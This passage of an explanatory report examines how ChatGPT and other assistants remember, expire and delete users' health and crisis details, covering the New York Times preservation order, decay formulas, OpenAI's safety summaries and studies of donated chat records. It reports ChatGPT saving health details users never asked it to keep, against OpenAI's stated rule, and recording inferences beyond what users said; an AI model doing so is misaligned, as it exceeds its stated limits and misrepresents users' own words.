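If Tomas deletes the line from the summary while the May chat still exists, ChatGPT could use the chat to write the line again. The same could happen after he chooses "Delete and turn off memory", so he would need to delete the chats before turning memory back on.

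Even if Tomas does all of this on 1 October, OpenAI has until the end of the month to erase the chats from its systems. It may keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from his account, as well as data it must keep for security or legal reasons. He can't fully check the result, because neither the summary nor the Sources panel shows everything ChatGPT can use. Researchers have tested whether assistants reveal facts after deletion, but Tomas can do little more than ask ChatGPT what it remembers and see whether it mentions epilepsy.

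### The court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 the legal exception applied to most ChatGPT users for more than four months. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025 Ona T. Wang, the judge supervising the evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked to delete. OpenAI objected that users had requested these deletions and that privacy laws provided for them.

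By May OpenAI had not said whether it would set the data aside voluntarily, so on 13 May Judge Wang ordered it, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Its wording also covered temporary chats, because OpenAI would normally have deleted them within 30 days.

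According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. Private individuals, the people most likely to bring a health crisis to ChatGPT, therefore had less protection than large organizations.

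OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also required OpenAI to keep chats that many others had deleted for more ordinary reasons.

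OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever their users were.

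In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. That includes data from before the order, presumably because chats deleted in April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. OpenAI may therefore still hold a chat about an overdose that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025, but it no longer has to keep the same chat from someone in Dublin. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. If so, the order did not return deleted chats to ChatGPT's memory and would not have affected the advice it later gave anyone. But the order did prevent OpenAI from keeping its promise to erase chats within 30 days, which people had relied on.

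The publishers also sought to see chats, which OpenAI treats as a separate dispute from the one over keeping deleted chats. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang had considered sufficient: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs. OpenAI complied, and in March Wang ordered it to produce a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

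Removing names and addresses protects a long account of a crisis less than it protects a request for a recipe, because someone who knows the person can recognize them from the story. The risk is not limited to OpenAI's users. Anthropic and Google also reserve the right to keep data for legal reasons, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in litigation.

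## Proposals for making entries expire, and crisis notes kept for safety

Temporary chats and memory pages help only people who think to use them. With expiry, the system would delete a memory entry, or stop using it, after a set time or event, without any action from the user. Ruth's anxiety entry could have been gone by September even if she never knew it existed.

The case for expiry still rests mainly on reasoning about design. Researchers have tested forgetting rules on simulated users and invented life histories, but nobody seems to have published a trial of whether advice improves after real people's health entries expire. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun keeping short-lived notes about serious risk, on the grounds that an assistant sometimes needs to remember a crisis.

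### Deleting, fading, rewriting and blocking

A fixed time limit, such as deleting each entry after 30 days, is the easiest kind of expiry to explain. Google applies such a limit to whole Gemini chats, and FENCE, a research prototype, has chats that vanish. But a single limit for every entry would keep a lasting fact, such as an allergy, for only as long as a mention of one bad night.

With gradual decay, an entry loses weight as it ages. An old entry then has to match the user's question more closely before the system adds it to the context. Some designs also delete an entry once its weight falls below a threshold.

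A system can instead rewrite an entry in the past tense, as ChatGPT's memory summary does with a finished trip to Singapore. OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on tests where the right answer changes over time, but its examples are about travel and a birthday party. For Ruth, this method might produce "User had panic attacks in March 2026", which restores the date that the original entry lost. The past tense also implies that the attacks have stopped, though nobody has asked her whether they have, and the entry could still influence the assistant's advice about a promotion.

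Reversible blocking takes an entry out of use but keeps it so that the user or the system can restore it. Some users have asked researchers for this, or for time limits. ChatGPT gained something similar in October 2025, when it began moving less important saved memories into the background for paying users on the web, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users can change an entry's priority and restore earlier versions of their saved memories. OpenAI's stated aim was to stop the memory store from filling up, not to protect health details. Blocking could keep old distress out of an answer, but anyone who got into the account could still find the record.

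### Why a common decay rule keeps a crisis longest

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes three kinds of forgetting rules, based on an entry's age, how often the system retrieves it, or its importance. Many designs combine age and retrieval frequency, which works badly for entries about a crisis.

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, took their rule from the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

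R = e^(−t/S)

R is the share of the memory that remains, t is the time since the system last recalled it, and S is its strength. An entry starts with S = 1. Each time the system recalls the entry, S rises by 1 and t goes back to zero. If t is in days, the rule gives these values:

| Days since last recall | R when S = 1 | R when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 25% |
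| 15 | Almost 0 | 5% |

If the system deletes entries when R falls to 5%, an entry lasts S × ln(20) days, or about 3 × S, after its last recall. Suppose Ruth mentions a penicillin allergy once, and brings up her panic attacks and then returns to them on four later nights. The allergy, which a doctor would most want kept, would be deleted after three days, while the panic attacks would stay for 15 days after the last of those nights. If she talked about them every day during a month-long crisis, S would reach 31 and the entry would last another three months.

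*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) reuses the rule in a companion design where every retrieval strengthens a memory. If an assistant built this way retrieved the anxiety entry while advising Ruth on her promotion, the retrieval would delay the entry's expiry, even if Ruth hadn't mentioned her anxiety and the entry wasn't relevant.

Zhong and colleagues call their rule exploratory and highly simplified, and they intended it to make a companion seem more natural, not to protect privacy. Their main quantitative test measured what the system could recall, using 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversations. The later companion's designers added a deletion threshold but did not simulate the passage of time, so their tests did not cover forgetting.

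A different decay curve does not solve the problem. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a Weibull function, which can make an entry fade quickly at first or hold steady and then drop, but the function still measures time from the last successful retrieval. ChatGPT's ranking of saved memories has a similar bias, because it considers how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. Counting from the day the system created the entry would remove the bias, but the entry about the allergy would then expire on the same day as the one about the panic attacks.

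Other rules delete entries only when the memory store exceeds its limit. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six of them, including deleting the oldest entry, deleting the least recently used one, and a hybrid of several methods. The paper's design can also account for how sensitive an entry is. Over 300 simulation runs, the hybrid had the best combined score for coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. But OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats, so a rule of this type might never delete anything there.

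### Setting a lifespan by the kind of fact

*Fortunate Recall* goes further in separating lasting facts, such as an allergy, from passing ones, such as a bad night. It assigns each fact to one of 11 categories, each with its own half-life, the time in which a fact loses half its weight. The half-life is four days for logistics, 12 for health and 19 for identity. Within health, it treats chronic conditions such as diabetes much like identity and lets acute ones such as flu expire. Appointments and deadlines expire by the date of the event. The half-lives affect ranking but do not delete anything by themselves. Frequent use still makes a fact last longer.

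On questions about expired logistics, the system passed 88% of the time, compared with 65% for Mem0, a widely used memory tool. It did worse when users took something back. It detected 19 of 40 scripted retractions and cleanly suppressed the old fact in only two, which suggests that telling an assistant "I'm over that now" may not be enough. The 40 users were synthetic, and language models judged the answers.

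Telling lasting facts from passing ones is the harder problem. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested memory stored in a model's own parameters on 909 invented life histories, each covering two to four years. A single decay rate either lost stable facts too soon or kept passing ones too long. The content of a fact alone could explain at most 36% of the variation in how long it stayed valid, because the same statement, such as "I can't sleep", could be true of one user for years and of another only briefly. Their system therefore also used each person's history, and reached 56% accuracy averaged over five kinds of memory, compared with 50% for a similar system that stored text. A language model generated the life histories and the facts' expiry dates, so the 36% figure may not hold for real people.

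A simpler check could run before the system saves anything. *PGMem* (2026), a memory design for personalized agents, instructs a language model to record a trait only if it would still be true of the user "in general", with no time or place attached. Ruth's trouble sleeping "this week" should fail that test. Dash and colleagues similarly distinguish momentary emotions from a person's more durable beliefs and intentions. But the model has to guess how Ruth would describe herself in general, and on that night in March she herself might have given a bleak answer.

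### When a crisis starts and when it is over

An expiry rule for crises needs a starting point, which is not always clear at the time. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test set for judging suicide risk in Chinese group chats, high-risk cues appeared only after several turns. By the time a system recognized a crisis, it might already have saved "User is not sleeping" and "User has stopped seeing friends" as ordinary entries with no expiry. The system would then have to find those entries and set them to expire.

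The end could be a date, such as 30 days after the last mention, or it could depend on signs of recovery. *Remembering Is Not Enough* offers a detailed version of the second approach, which the researchers developed with three clinicians. A user passes through four states:

- Acute: the crisis is happening and the user needs immediate help.
- Settling: the immediate danger has passed but the user is still hurting.
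- Open: the user is ready to think about next steps.
- Rebuilding: the user is returning to routine and longer-term support.

The user moves forward one state after two separate messages show particular signs. For example, a user can leave Acute after an anxiety crisis only when their physical symptoms have improved and they no longer feel a sense of immediate doom. After suicidal thoughts, the signs include undoing preparations, such as throwing away pills. A new crisis returns the user to Acute from any state.

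The researchers built these states to judge the timing of an assistant's advice, not to delete memories. If the states were used for expiry, Ruth would have stayed in Acute indefinitely because she never mentioned her panic attacks again. A memory rule would need a fallback date for people who stop talking about a crisis, even though silence can mean recovery, shame or a decision to seek help elsewhere.

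An assistant could ask the user whether a crisis is over, but a question like "Are you still having panic attacks?" brings the subject back, and some people say they are fine when they are not. A model can judge without asking, but it can misread the person. The researchers simulated 14,256 conversation histories, based on chats donated by 22 users, with a crisis halfway through. Among simulated users who did not return to an anxiety crisis and were ready to move on, 42% of the assistant's advice still lagged behind their recovery. The figure was 26% after suicidal thoughts and 19% after self-harm. A model that misjudges recovery this often could also keep an entry too long.

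Recurrence is the best argument for blocking an entry instead of deleting it. If Ruth's panic attacks returned in November, an assistant that had deleted the March entry would treat them as new, and might not suggest telling a doctor that they had come back. The system could restore a blocked entry. But blocking would require it to keep a record of every past crisis in case of another, which is much of what expiry was supposed to prevent.

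An allergy usually needs no expiry period, but the system may have to judge from one sentence whether the user has one. "I came out in hives after eating prawns" could describe a lasting allergy or a single reaction with another cause. Asking the user is reasonable, since the question is unlikely to cause distress and a wrong guess could be dangerous.

### The cost of forgetting too early or too late

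The two errors differ in cost, and so the right moment to forget differs too. If p is the probability that an entry is still true, the system should keep it as long as

p × (cost of forgetting a true entry) > (1 − p) × (cost of keeping a false one)

If forgetting an allergy were 99 times as bad as needlessly avoiding a food, the entry should stay until p fell to 1%. If the two errors were equally bad for Ruth's anxiety, that entry should go when p fell below 50%. These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also leaves out the harm that a true entry can do if it leaks or influences an unrelated answer.

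A user who notices that the assistant has forgotten something can say it again. But Ruth could not object to an entry that influenced the advice she received without being mentioned in it. For most passing distress, forgetting too early is therefore probably safer than remembering too long. Acute danger is different, because someone planning to harm themselves may not repeat what they said last week.

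Forgetting can also make care worse, because an assistant cannot follow up on a crisis it has forgotten. In the same simulations, the assistant often left out support that clinicians expected, most commonly a follow-up with the user or a plan for next steps. But the assistant had memory in every run, so the study cannot show whether expiry would have reduced the lagging advice or made these omissions worse.

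Some memory benchmarks test whether an assistant remembers a user's distress. In one example from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a user feels "hollow" after a boss shouts at them over a mistake, and weeks later mentions redesigning the workflow and asking two coworkers to check it. To respond correctly, the assistant has to recall the distress and infer that lingering anxiety explains the caution. A developer who trained an assistant to do well on such questions would have a reason not to let the entry expire.

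### OpenAI's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats. For example, someone might write on Sunday about wanting to die, then ask in a new chat on Tuesday how much of a common medicine is too much. Without context from the first chat, the Tuesday question could seem like a routine one about safety.

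A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says the notes may matter in rare, high-risk situations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI does not publish the threshold for creating a note or how long it keeps the notes, beyond saying "only for a limited time".

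OpenAI keeps safety summaries separate from personalization and long-term memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details or suggest safer alternatives. If ChatGPT had written a safety summary about Ruth in March, that summary should not have affected her question about the promotion, even if it still existed in September. In terms of contextual integrity, OpenAI has narrowed the transmission principle from "for any question" to "for a question that suggests danger".

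OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row directly concerns memory between chats, and it combines the effect of the notes with the effect of training ChatGPT to use them. OpenAI gives no starting rates. If the gains are relative, 39% could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 10% to 14%, or from 60% to 83%. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI reports no results for real users in danger.

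The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower factuality score matters because a note, like Ruth's memory entry, can add something the user never said. It is also hard to tell from an average how many notes were badly wrong. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but OpenAI does not report a separate test on people who have recovered from a crisis, or on people whom the system wrongly considered at risk.

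### Forgetting a crisis and noticing a pattern

OpenAI says it keeps the notes because some risks become clear only over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes the same point about violence, noting that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. If every mention of distress expired overnight, ChatGPT could not detect such a pattern.

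*SuiChat-CN* supports part of this argument. It tested a range of models, including more than 40 large language models, and found that they assessed suicide risk worse without the surrounding dialogue. But it studied public Telegram groups and the messages around a warning sign, so its result supports reading a conversation as a whole and is much weaker evidence for keeping a note for weeks.

The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) says that memory can help track a person's progress, but warns that it can also sustain delusions from one conversation to the next. It adds that assistants with memory can still miss escalating risk.

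ChatGPT has so many users that errors are hard to avoid. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, OpenAI has said that more than a million of its 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts, or about one in 800. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 900,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly. OpenAI has not published its error rates, and its notes are meant for a narrower group, but even an accurate system could write many notes about people like Ruth, who asked a worried question and was in no danger.

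The two arguments conflict less if the system keeps safety notes separate from ordinary memory. It could delete Ruth's panic attacks from ordinary memory within days, but keep a note about real danger somewhat longer and use it only when responding to dangerous requests. This works only if the two stay separate and the note does expire. OpenAI has published no outside test of either condition.

### What users can see or delete

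ChatGPT may use safety context from earlier chats even when memory is off or the chat is temporary, including Unpersonalized temporary chats. OpenAI does not say whether a temporary chat can itself lead to a safety summary.

OpenAI does not describe a way to see, correct or delete a safety summary in the announcement or on its help pages for memory and temporary chats. It also does not say whether deleting the original chat removes a summary based on it. If a mistaken summary led ChatGPT to refuse to answer Ruth's simple question about sleeping pills in April, she could not tell whether the summary or the wording of her question had caused the refusal.

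With a delete button, a person in danger could remove the warning just before asking for harmful information. That is a reason not to offer one, but it doesn't justify hiding the note's existence or its expiry date. OpenAI could let users read and dispute a note without letting them erase it at once. However, a blunt line about suicide could upset someone who is already struggling, or be the first thing a relative sees on a shared computer.

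OpenAI gives users more control over another safeguard, Trusted Contact, which lets adult users nominate someone for the company to alert if the user seems likely to harm themselves. The contact must accept the role, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before sending an alert. Engadget reports that the contact receives no transcript. Asking for consent first makes sense because alerting a friend is a bigger step than keeping a private note. But users who never nominate a contact can still have a safety summary, and OpenAI describes no setting that lets them refuse one.

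## What donated ChatGPT records show was stored

Outside researchers cannot inspect ChatGPT's memory, but users can download their own records and donate them. Three analyses of donated records count what ChatGPT saved about people, including details about their health. They cover the older memory, which stored a list of separate entries, up to the first weeks of 2026. At that time, OpenAI's FAQ still included the rule against saving health details unless the user asked.

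### From a download to a memory entry

A user who requests an export gets a ZIP file containing their chat history. In the donated files, each message had a label showing whether it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. When ChatGPT saved a memory, it called the "bio" tool, which returned the phrase "model set context updated". Dash and colleagues searched for that phrase, then traced back to ChatGPT's call, which contained the text of the memory, and to the user's message just before it.

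The researchers therefore took the entries from old chats rather than from the memory page. An export shows that ChatGPT wrote an entry, but the user may have deleted that entry later. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export cannot restore deleted chats, so the researchers never saw entries written in chats that donors had deleted, even if the entries were still in memory. People who regret a conversation about suicide are probably more likely to delete it, so the data may undercount crises.

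The donors came from two groups. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies, and Dash and colleagues used 80 of them. Donors needed at least 100 conversations spread over at least 90 days, and received $5 for sharing them. Most of the 80 lived in the United States or western Europe.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the second, larger group: 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated 202,590 conversations through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks. A script on each donor's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

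Garimella appears to have used this second group, as do Zaman and Hoque. Zaman and Hoque start from the same totals, 1,252 users and 202,590 conversations, and then drop people with very short histories. Garimella cites the same dataset, and both analyses found memory entries for exactly 766 users. So the three analyses cover only two separate groups of people, and where Garimella agrees with Zaman and Hoque, the agreement is not a replication.

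| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors examined | 80 | 1,057 | About 1,200 |
| Donors with memory entries | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| Entries | 2,050 | 7,051 "logs" | 12,112 |
| Model that labelled them | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 95% | 99.4% |

Zaman and Hoque combined all the entries from each conversation before labelling them, which probably explains why their total is lower than Garimella's. The two totals imply about 1.7 entries per conversation that produced any, close to the 1.9 in Dash and colleagues' data.

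### Who asked for the entries

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each save for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget" to find out whether the user had asked for the entry. They found a request in 84 cases, about 4%, from only 25 donors. Zaman and Hoque used a list that included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases, and counted any phrase at least 80% similar to one on the list to allow for misspellings. They detected requests in 4.64% of cases.

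A keyword search can count "How do I save this file?" as a request for a memory because it contains a trigger word, and miss "I'm vegan, so bear that in mind from now on", which contains none of the four words above. Dash and colleagues give only English trigger words, although 30 of the 65 donors with entries wrote mainly in other languages. Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6% of entries, about an eighth of the rate that Zaman and Hoque found among the same people. Garimella does not explain how GPT-5 recognized a request, and the text of an entry would seldom reveal one.

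Even so, large errors would not change the main finding. If the keyword searches had missed four out of five real requests, users would have requested a little over 20% of the entries, and ChatGPT would still have saved more than three quarters on its own.

OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask", in an FAQ that Dash and colleagues copied in January 2026. Zaman and Hoque point to another line in the FAQ, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", and conclude that ChatGPT extracted entries without users' consent. Exports cannot show whether users consented, because they do not record what donors saw or understood at the time. Some donors may have noticed the "memory updated" message and been content to keep the entry, but when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the message did not appear every time.

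### How much of it was about health

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label all 2,050 entries. It found special-category data in 151 of them, or 7%. Health was the most common kind, appearing in 61% of those 151, or about 92 entries. One health entry, in Italian, recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis.

Those 92 health entries are only 4.5% of the total, but about 23 of the 65 donors with any entries (35%) had at least one. Such a small share of entries can be spread across so many people because donors had about 32 entries each on average. The 23 donors averaged about four health entries each.

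The health entries were also more concentrated than chance would make them. If ChatGPT had scattered them at random over 65 lists of 32 entries, the share of people with at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.045)^32 ≈ 77%

The real figure was less than half that, as expected if some people often discuss an illness and others hardly ever do. The 35% is also imprecise, because with only 65 people, the share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly half. It also describes heavy users. The 300 people in the full Prolific group averaged 461 conversations each, according to Karnam and colleagues, and someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month would have a much shorter list.

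Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand to check the model. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, averaged over personal data in general and special-category data. Special-category data was so rare that even a small error rate could greatly distort the count. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of the entries that held no such data, nearly 60 of the 151 it flagged would be false alarms. It may also have missed entries that did hold such data.

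Zaman and Hoque report a far higher figure, counting health disclosures in 2,899 of their 7,051 memory logs (41%). But they also scored each log for privacy risk from 1 to 5, and 5,760 logs (82%) scored 1, which their instructions define as "No personal health data shared" or a purely general query. At least 1,608 logs must therefore have received both a health category and a score that means they contained no health information.

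The labelling model's instructions, which Zaman and Hoque print in full, may explain this. Llama had to choose whichever of seven categories posed the highest privacy risk, and it had no option for "no health data". The category it chose most often, for 1,805 of the 2,899 logs, covers a person's age, gender or job when given as background to a medical question. Ages and jobs are common in memory lists, even those of people who have never asked a medical question. Zaman and Hoque's example of this category is a 74-year-old grandfather who looks after a toddler in a house with steep stairs.

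The risk scores are more believable. By that measure, 1,291 logs (18%) contain some health information, much of it probably about diet, exercise or age. Only 380 (5.4%) scored 3 or more, which covers active symptoms, health hazards at home, named clinics and stigmatized conditions. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, 4.5%, although the definitions differ and a log can hold several entries.

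Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of Llama's answers by hand and judged 94% of them correct. They could see Llama's answers and reasons as they checked, which makes it easier to agree than if they had labelled from scratch. They attribute the errors to borderline cases between symptoms and clinic names, and do not mention the conflict between categories and scores.

Neither paper reports how many health entries nobody had requested, which is the number needed to test OpenAI's rule, but a minimum can be calculated. Dash and colleagues detected 84 requests and about 92 health entries, so even if every request had concerned health, about eight health entries would have been unrequested. The same calculation gives at least 53 unrequested logs in Zaman and Hoque's data, counting only those that scored 3 or more. These minimums assume that the labels are right and that the searches caught every request.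 The real numbers are probably much higher, since people also ask ChatGPT to remember other details, such as their name or preferred tone. It seems safe to say that the exclusion sometimes failed, but the data don't show how often.

Garimella looked for specific kinds of sensitive entry but gives no total for health. About 65% of the 12,112 entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. GPT-5 classed 23 entries as medical records. One listed six medicines, five of them with a strength or dose, and others described fertility treatment. GPT-5 marked 84 entries as "highly sensitive". These belonged to 46 people, or 6% of those with any memory.

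This is the only one of the three analyses that looked specifically for crises. The 84 entries include mental-health crises, addiction, trauma and domestic violence, but also immigration status, financial distress and signs that the user was a minor. Garimella does not break the number down, so few of the entries may be about mental-health crises. Garimella calls the work a first pass that needs manual checking. It took a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than $10.

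### Feelings, and symptoms that became traits

The psychological scheme that Dash and colleagues added can identify distress that has no diagnosis attached. GPT-4o found a feeling, wish, intention or belief in 52% of entries. These labels were more reliable than the GDPR ones, as the two researchers agreed with each other on 96% of them and with the model on 93%.

Most of these entries recorded wishes and preferences, which are mostly harmless. But 153 recorded an emotion, and they belonged to 30 of the 65 people (46%), according to Dash and colleagues. More people had an emotion stored in memory than a health fact. One entry began "User has been feeling lonely at times". Not every emotion is painful, and some of these entries may also be among the 92 about health, but a filter that looked only for medical terms would probably miss many of them.

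Dash and colleagues take the fact that wishes and intentions far outnumber emotions as a sign that ChatGPT favored lasting information over passing moods, as OpenAI said it should. However, the labels describe the kind of statement in each entry, not how long it stayed true, and nobody followed up with the 30 people to ask whether the feeling had passed.

Garimella also used GPT-5 to assess the combined memories of each of 577 people who had at least three entries. GPT-5 classified 64 of them (11%) as relying on ChatGPT for medical advice and 46 (8%) as depending on it for mental-health support in place of therapy. A handful of short notes written by another model is weak evidence for a judgment as serious as dependence. The notes also leave out any friends, doctors or therapists the person didn't mention.

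Dash and colleagues compared each memory entry with what the user had written, and report that 84% were directly grounded in the user's own words. That figure is based on word overlap between the entry and the user's whole history, so it cannot detect a change of meaning. For Ruth, an entry reading "User cannot sleep" would have matched her message well even though it omitted "this week".

GPT-4o also judged whether each memory entry followed from the conversations. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries in the last group may be accurate, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Others go slightly beyond what the user said. For example, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for "bands like Nirvana." A similar inference from a question about a medicine could produce a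 false health record.

Zaman and Hoque present the persistent cough as one of several passing details that were recorded as traits. Another entry records "an ongoing issue with peripheral numbness in their right foot", and a third describes a user's outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. The entries read like descriptions of a person rather than notes on a question. But Zaman and Hoque print them without the messages that led to them, so a reader cannot tell how long the user said a problem had lasted. The researchers also had a language model replace identifying details with invented ones before publication, which protects the donors but makes the wording less reliable as evidence.

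### Did ChatGPT hold health details back?

Zaman and Hoque labelled both conversations and memory logs. If ChatGPT was filtering out health details, sensitive subjects should be rarer in memory than in the chats. The next table compares the counts. Most of the conversation counts are approximate because they were calculated from percentages.

| Category | Conversations | Memory logs | Logs per 100 conversations |
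|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or job as medical background | 15,000 | 1,805 | 12 |
| Diet, exercise, sleep, supplements | 9,600 | 496 | 5 |
| Symptoms | 6,100 | 125 | 2 |
| Named hospitals, clinics or doctors | 3,300 | 187 | 6 |
| Stigmatized conditions | 3,100 | 135 | 4 |
| Patient numbers and similar identifiers | 632 | 68 | 11 |
| Living conditions that affect health | 230 | 83 | 37 |

The stigmatized conditions are mental health, sexual and reproductive health, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and substance use. Across all 179,057 conversations, health-related or not, about four in every 100 produced a memory log. ChatGPT appears to have saved symptoms at about half that rate and stigmatized conditions at about the same rate. This would be strange if a filter were in use, because it should have excluded details about mental health and HIV first.

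The ratios don't support so strong a conclusion. Zaman and Hoque counted the two columns separately and did not trace which chat led to which log. A conversation about depression could have produced a log that Llama classified under the person's age, or no log at all because ChatGPT had recorded the depression months earlier. The chats also go back to December 2022, more than a year before ChatGPT had a memory feature, and some donors may have switched memory off.

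The logs also have the labelling problem described above. Under the scoring instructions, every stigmatized condition and patient identifier should score 5, but Llama put 203 logs in those two categories and gave only 96 logs a 5. The figure of 37 for living conditions is also more likely to come from Llama applying the category differently to chats and to memory than from ChatGPT being especially prone to store such details.

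Even a reliable low ratio for symptoms would have two possible explanations, and the counts would look the same under both. ChatGPT might have left out a headache because it was a health detail, as OpenAI intended, or because it seemed to be of no use a month later, like a question about tonight's dinner.

The conversation counts are probably too high. Zaman and Hoque find personal health information in 21% of conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the same labelling model on 1.24 million messages from the same group of donors, but sorted them into 20 kinds of personal information. About 22,700 messages fell under physical or mental health. Even if each came from a different conversation, that would be only 11% of conversations. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since Zaman and Garimella put moods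 in a separate category, while Zaman and Hoque count diets and ages.

In Zaman and Hoque's scores, the two highest risk levels account for 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory logs. These scores do not support their claim that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits".

While building a tool for rewording prompts, Dash and colleagues trained models to imitate how ChatGPT saves memories, then had them write entries for prompts from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Some rise was to be expected whatever ChatGPT had done, because the researchers had already removed prompts with no sensitive content, so the increase may not mean that ChatGPT had been even slightly selective.

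A filter may not be able to separate these details neatly from the requests they appear in. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella picked 400 conversations in which people mostly expressed feelings or reflections, and one of the two researchers read each in full. Nearly all included a request that couldn't be answered without the personal details, as when a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A system that looks for useful context to save will therefore find it in these personal details.

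### Donors, and the memory that replaced the list

Donation is voluntary, and people with a painful history in their chats have good reason to refuse $5 for them. Their absence would make the counts too low, while the heavy use that Karnam and colleagues required would make the share of people affected too high. The Clickworker donors did not need a long chat history, but two thirds were men, and all did paid online tasks. OpenAI says members of Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export their own data, so these studies probably reveal little about what people tell ChatGPT on a work account.

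A bigger limitation is that none of the three analyses examined the memory summary that replaced the list of entries. OpenAI now calls the list "legacy saved memories", and only some users can still choose it. ChatGPT was already using a summary while many of these donors were chatting, so a donor with no health entry on the list could have had a paragraph about their depression in the summary, and the researchers would have counted that person as unaffected.

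The finding that ChatGPT saved nearly all entries without being asked still applies, since a background process now writes the summary, but the proportions of health entries do not. The summary might contain more health information, because it draws on whole conversations, or less, if OpenAI filters it better. Donated records may not be enough to tell, because Zaman and Hoque found that by September 2026 exports no longer seemed to include memory entries. Donors could still copy the summary ChatGPT shows them, but that version may be incomplete.

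## Controlled tests of storage, deletion and later use

Donated records show what ChatGPT wrote to one list of memories, but not what an assistant stores where the user can't see it, or whether it retains a fact after the user deletes it. Researchers can test for both by opening accounts for invented people, telling an assistant a known set of facts and checking which ones appear in its later responses.

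### Two invented people and 83 facts

Jarin and colleagues ran controlled tests in June and July 2026 on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They created two fictional people and gave each 83 personal details in 11 categories, ranging from names and salaries to medical conditions, drug use and self-harm. They then used browser automation scripts to chat with the assistants through free accounts. They ran about 3,800 sessions containing some 60,000 turns.

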